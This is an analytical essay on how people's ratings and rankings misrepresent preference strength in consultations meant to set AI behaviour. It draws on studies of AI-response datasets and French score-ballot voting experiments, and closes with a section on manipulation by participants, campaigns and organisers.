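Suppose a participant in a consultation gives the principle "always add a safety warning" +10 on a scale from −10 to +10. She may care about it that much. She may also have had no view until she read the question, give high scores to almost everything, or feel only +4 and exaggerate to outweigh people who disagree. The +10 looks the same in each case, and a remedy for one of these problems can make another worse.

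### Answers with no settled view behind them

People often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly correlated. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a change of wording can change the answer.

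*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for both problems in PRISM, the dataset of scored AI replies used for DemPO, and in PluriHarms, a dataset of prompts rated from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs, which fits the overall 20% only if the more consistent people supplied most of the pairs.

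In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt and the reply were identical both times. The researchers judged 25 of these to be non-attitudes, 14 to be preferences constructed on the spot, 4 to be mistakes in doing the task and 1 to be a real but unsettled opinion. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. These counts cover only the repeats with inconsistent scores, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are. PRISM participants also scored several replies to each message, so the same reply may have seemed better or worse depending on the others.

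PluriHarms contains three pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. A person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Random errors would largely cancel out in a big group, but these errors did not. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters judged prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They describe the 13 points as an effect of filtering, but in their analysis it is the gap between the two halves. If both halves rated the same prompts, dropping the less consistent half would raise the average by only about 6.6 points.

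Filtering may not bring the verdicts closer to what people want. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, and this alone could link consistency with high harm ratings. A consistency filter would also keep a participant who deliberately exaggerates, giving 100 to whatever she wants the assistant to refuse, while removing people who were unsure. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering improves reward models.

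Some evidence suggests that people know when their preferences are strong. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses and repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The Bradley-Terry model would predict this difference, but with so few people it could be due to chance. The researchers then tested their models only on the "much better" judgements, which in effect gave weak preferences no weight.

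Asking people the same question again can't show whether they understand it differently from one another. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 PRISM participants' own descriptions of how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But some people wanted claims with sources, others wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. If two of these people each give "be truthful" +10, their scores are added together even though they support different policies. Ranking the principle first would hide the same disagreement. Participants who judge actual responses can at least see what they are choosing between.

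### When ratings and rankings disagree

In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), annotators rated AI responses from 1 to 7 and separately said which of two responses was better, or that they were equal. The preferences implied by the ratings disagreed with the direct choices in 58% of 500 human comparisons. According to *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the same annotators gave both kinds of answer.

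The 58% figure is less serious than it sounds, because it includes every case where only one method produced a tie, and purely random answers would disagree about 67% of the time. The responses also came from Alpaca-7B, a small early model. People saw the responses in inconsistent pairs as closer in quality than those in consistent pairs, so mistakes about inconsistent pairs reduce welfare only slightly. But some of the disagreement was systematic. People tended to give higher ratings to responses packed with information, and to care more about accuracy when they compared two responses directly.

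The type of ballot also affected which system appeared better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on pairwise choices, using ratings and choices produced by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each model to pick the best of several replies. When people judged the results by pairwise choice, the system trained on choices improved on the original model's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the system trained on ratings by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4 points for the system trained on choices and 5 for the system trained on ratings.

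Pairwise choices seem to produce more agreement about order than ratings do. Zhao and colleagues asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings, both by rating them from 1 to 5 and by comparing them in pairs. On a measure where 1 means all the experts have the same order, agreement was 0.80 for the comparisons and 0.70 for the ratings. The experts made about 12 times as many comparisons as ratings, but the comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers used equal numbers of each. The comparisons could not place any painting on the 1-to-5 scale, so the researchers anchored the scale with paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on.

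Ranking a long list is also harder than comparing two options at a time. In an online experiment for *Tournament vs. Order Elicitation in Borda Aggregation*, Barokas, Choen and Darioshi had 366 people judge sets of ten options. When people made all 45 pairwise choices instead of writing a ranking, their error rate fell by about 30%. A ranked ballot can therefore misrepresent people's preferences even when people aren't asked how strongly they feel.

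### The same scale in different hands

Annotators also calibrate rating scales differently, as Zhao and colleagues point out, so an average rating reflects their habits with the scale as well as the quality of what they rated. A ballot full of extreme scores may come from such a habit, so it doesn't prove that the voter is being strategic.

The labels on a scale matter too. *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) describes a test of new ballots with 2,340 people at polling stations during the 2012 French presidential election. Everyone used an approval ballot and one score ballot. Some scored the ten candidates 0, 1 or 2, and others scored them −1, 0 or 1. Adding 1 to each score on the −1 to 1 ballot should make the two equivalent, but the average was then 0.82, compared with 0.56 on the 0 to 2 ballot. Marine Le Pen came fifth on the 0 to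 2 ballot and eighth on the −1 to 1 ballot. Part of the difference came from counting blanks as 0, which was the lowest score on one ballot and the middle score on the other.

The order of these voters' preferences was more stable. On the ballots with three scores, fewer than 4% of people scored a candidate they had not approved above one they had. On a scale from 0 to 20, 9% did so. These rates are much lower than the 58% for AI responses partly because they count only reversals, not ties. Voters had probably also thought more about presidential candidates than annotators had about a chatbot's replies.

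For the 2017 election, Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020), in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, removed the problem with blanks by counting them as the lowest score. They also handed out different ballots at random within the same polling stations. About 250 voters in Strasbourg used each of the two ballots below:

| Candidate | Average on 0, 1, 2 | Average on −1, 0, 1, plus 1 |
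|---|---|---|
| Mélenchon | **1.22** | 1.21 |
| Hamon | 1.09 | **1.28** |
| Macron | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| Le Pen | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Asselineau (little known) | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Cheminade (little known) | 0.14 | 0.37 |

Hamon moved ahead of Mélenchon on the ballot with the minus sign, but the lead was small enough to be due to chance, and Mélenchon led on both versions of a ballot with four scores. The gains for little-known candidates were more reliable. People were less willing to give an unfamiliar candidate the lowest score when it was −1 than when it was 0. An obscure principle might benefit in the same way on a scale from −10 to +10, like the one OpenAI used for CoVal.

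Longer scales had less effect on the results but changed how people filled in their ballots. At two polling stations in Hérouville-Saint-Clair, 661 voters scored candidates from 0 to 3 or from 0 to 5:

| How voters used the scale | 0 to 3 | 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Used the whole range | 83.5% | 65% |
| Used only the highest and lowest scores | 11.7% | 4.5% |

The theorem in *Preference Intensity Representation* implies that strategic voters in a large election can do just as well using only the two ends of the scale. Most of these voters used scores in between. However, their scores didn't affect who became president. Baujard and colleagues expect that voters would be more strategic if France adopted such a ballot, because parties and the media would explain the tactics.

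Voters who don't use the whole range lose influence, and this can change the result even if nobody lies. Suppose W is worth 0.3 to everyone in the running example, so R should beat F by 55 points to 45. If the 55 people who prefer R are reluctant to give top marks, they might score R at 0.6 and W at 0.18. R then gets only 33 points and W gets 23.4, so F wins with 45. If both groups were equally reluctant, all the totals would shrink by the same proportion and R would still win.

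The organiser can correct this by stretching each ballot so that its highest score becomes 1 and its lowest becomes 0. But some voters may give low scores because they don't care much about the decision and are happy to leave it to others. Stretching their ballots would give them influence they didn't want.

### Deliberate exaggeration

To show that someone is exaggerating, researchers need to know what she really wants. In a laboratory, they can control this by paying people according to which option wins. If an option is worth €10 to a participant and she ranks it last, below one worth nothing, they can see that her ballot misstates her preferences.

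Mata Pérez, Laruelle and colleagues (2014), in *Preference Intensity in Positional Voting*, used this method to study rankings of three options. They tested Borda and other rules that give the middle rank more points, and varied the prize participants received if their second-best option won. People manipulated less when the middle rank was worth more points and when the second prize was larger. The effect of the prize makes sense, because the usual way to manipulate is to rank the second-best option last to help the favourite. As the second prize gets closer to the first, people gain less if this works and lose more if the worst option wins.

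Group size also affected how often people voted strategically, but not in a simple way. The rules chose better outcomes in larger groups, where each person had less chance of changing the result. This suggests that strategic voting may do less damage in a consultation of a thousand people than in a small panel. But the experiment used rankings, so it doesn't show how much people would exaggerate on a score ballot.

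The storable votes experiment by Casella et al. (2006) let people show how strongly they felt by casting more votes on some decisions than on others, and welfare was close to the theory's predictions. That result may not apply to score ballots, because exaggerating on a score ballot doesn't leave a voter with fewer votes for other decisions.

The French experiments used real score ballots, but the votes had no consequences and the researchers didn't know the voters' true utilities. These experiments show that most people don't exaggerate as much as they could when nothing is at stake. The laboratory studies show that people respond to incentives. Neither set of studies shows how people would fill in a score ballot that determined how an AI system behaved.

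### Who would manipulate an AI consultation?

Misreporting is only one way to influence the result. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, groups the ways of manipulating an AI system based on society's values by what they change: whose values count, how the organisers measure those values, or how the organisers combine them. Some methods change society itself, in the most extreme case by killing everyone who disagrees. Others work through the design of the system, such as asking loaded questions or including only allies.

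Paid annotators usually have little reason to care which response wins. They mainly want to finish quickly and be offered more work, so they are more likely to be careless than to exaggerate. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete data, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.

Members of the public who take part in a consultation are more likely to care about the result. But if 1,000 people rate a principle on a scale from −10 to +10, one person can move the average by at most 0.02, so there is little reason to plan a strategy. Still, giving +10 instead of +4 takes no planning or effort, so people may do it just to make a point.

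Organised groups have a stronger motive to exaggerate because their members can act together. Their influence depends on how the survey's organisers recruit participants. Suppose 1% of the population supports a campaign, and these supporters would honestly rate a principle +4 but agree to rate it +10. A random sample of 1,000 people will include about ten supporters, and their exaggeration raises the average by 0.06. If anyone can join through a public link, the campaign might bring in 500 supporters alongside 1,000 other participants. Exaggerating then raises the average by 2 points, on top of the effect of their taking part. Random recruitment therefore protects against organised exaggeration more than changing the rating scale would.

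Organisers have the most power, since they choose the participants, the wording, the scale and the formula. They can also influence the result through decisions that look technical. In PluriHarms, the more consistent raters saw more harm in the prompts, so a company that wanted its assistant to refuse more requests could remove inconsistent raters and describe this as cleaning the data. Publishing the exclusion rules before collecting answers would make this harder.

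Baum uses "manipulation" broadly and does not think it is always wrong. Teaching people about ethics, for example, changes their values, and so might briefing participants before a consultation. He argues that the standard for telling good manipulation from bad can't come from the vote, because that standard affects which values the vote records.

None of the studies in this section tested whether people deliberately exaggerate in a real consultation about AI. An organiser could test this by telling a random half of participants that their scores will help decide a model's behaviour, and the other half that the scores are only for research. With 500 people in each half, a rise from 12% to 20% in ballots that use only the ends of the scale would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Higher stakes might also make people think more carefully, so the organiser would need to repeat some questions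 to see whether answers had become more extreme, more consistent or both.
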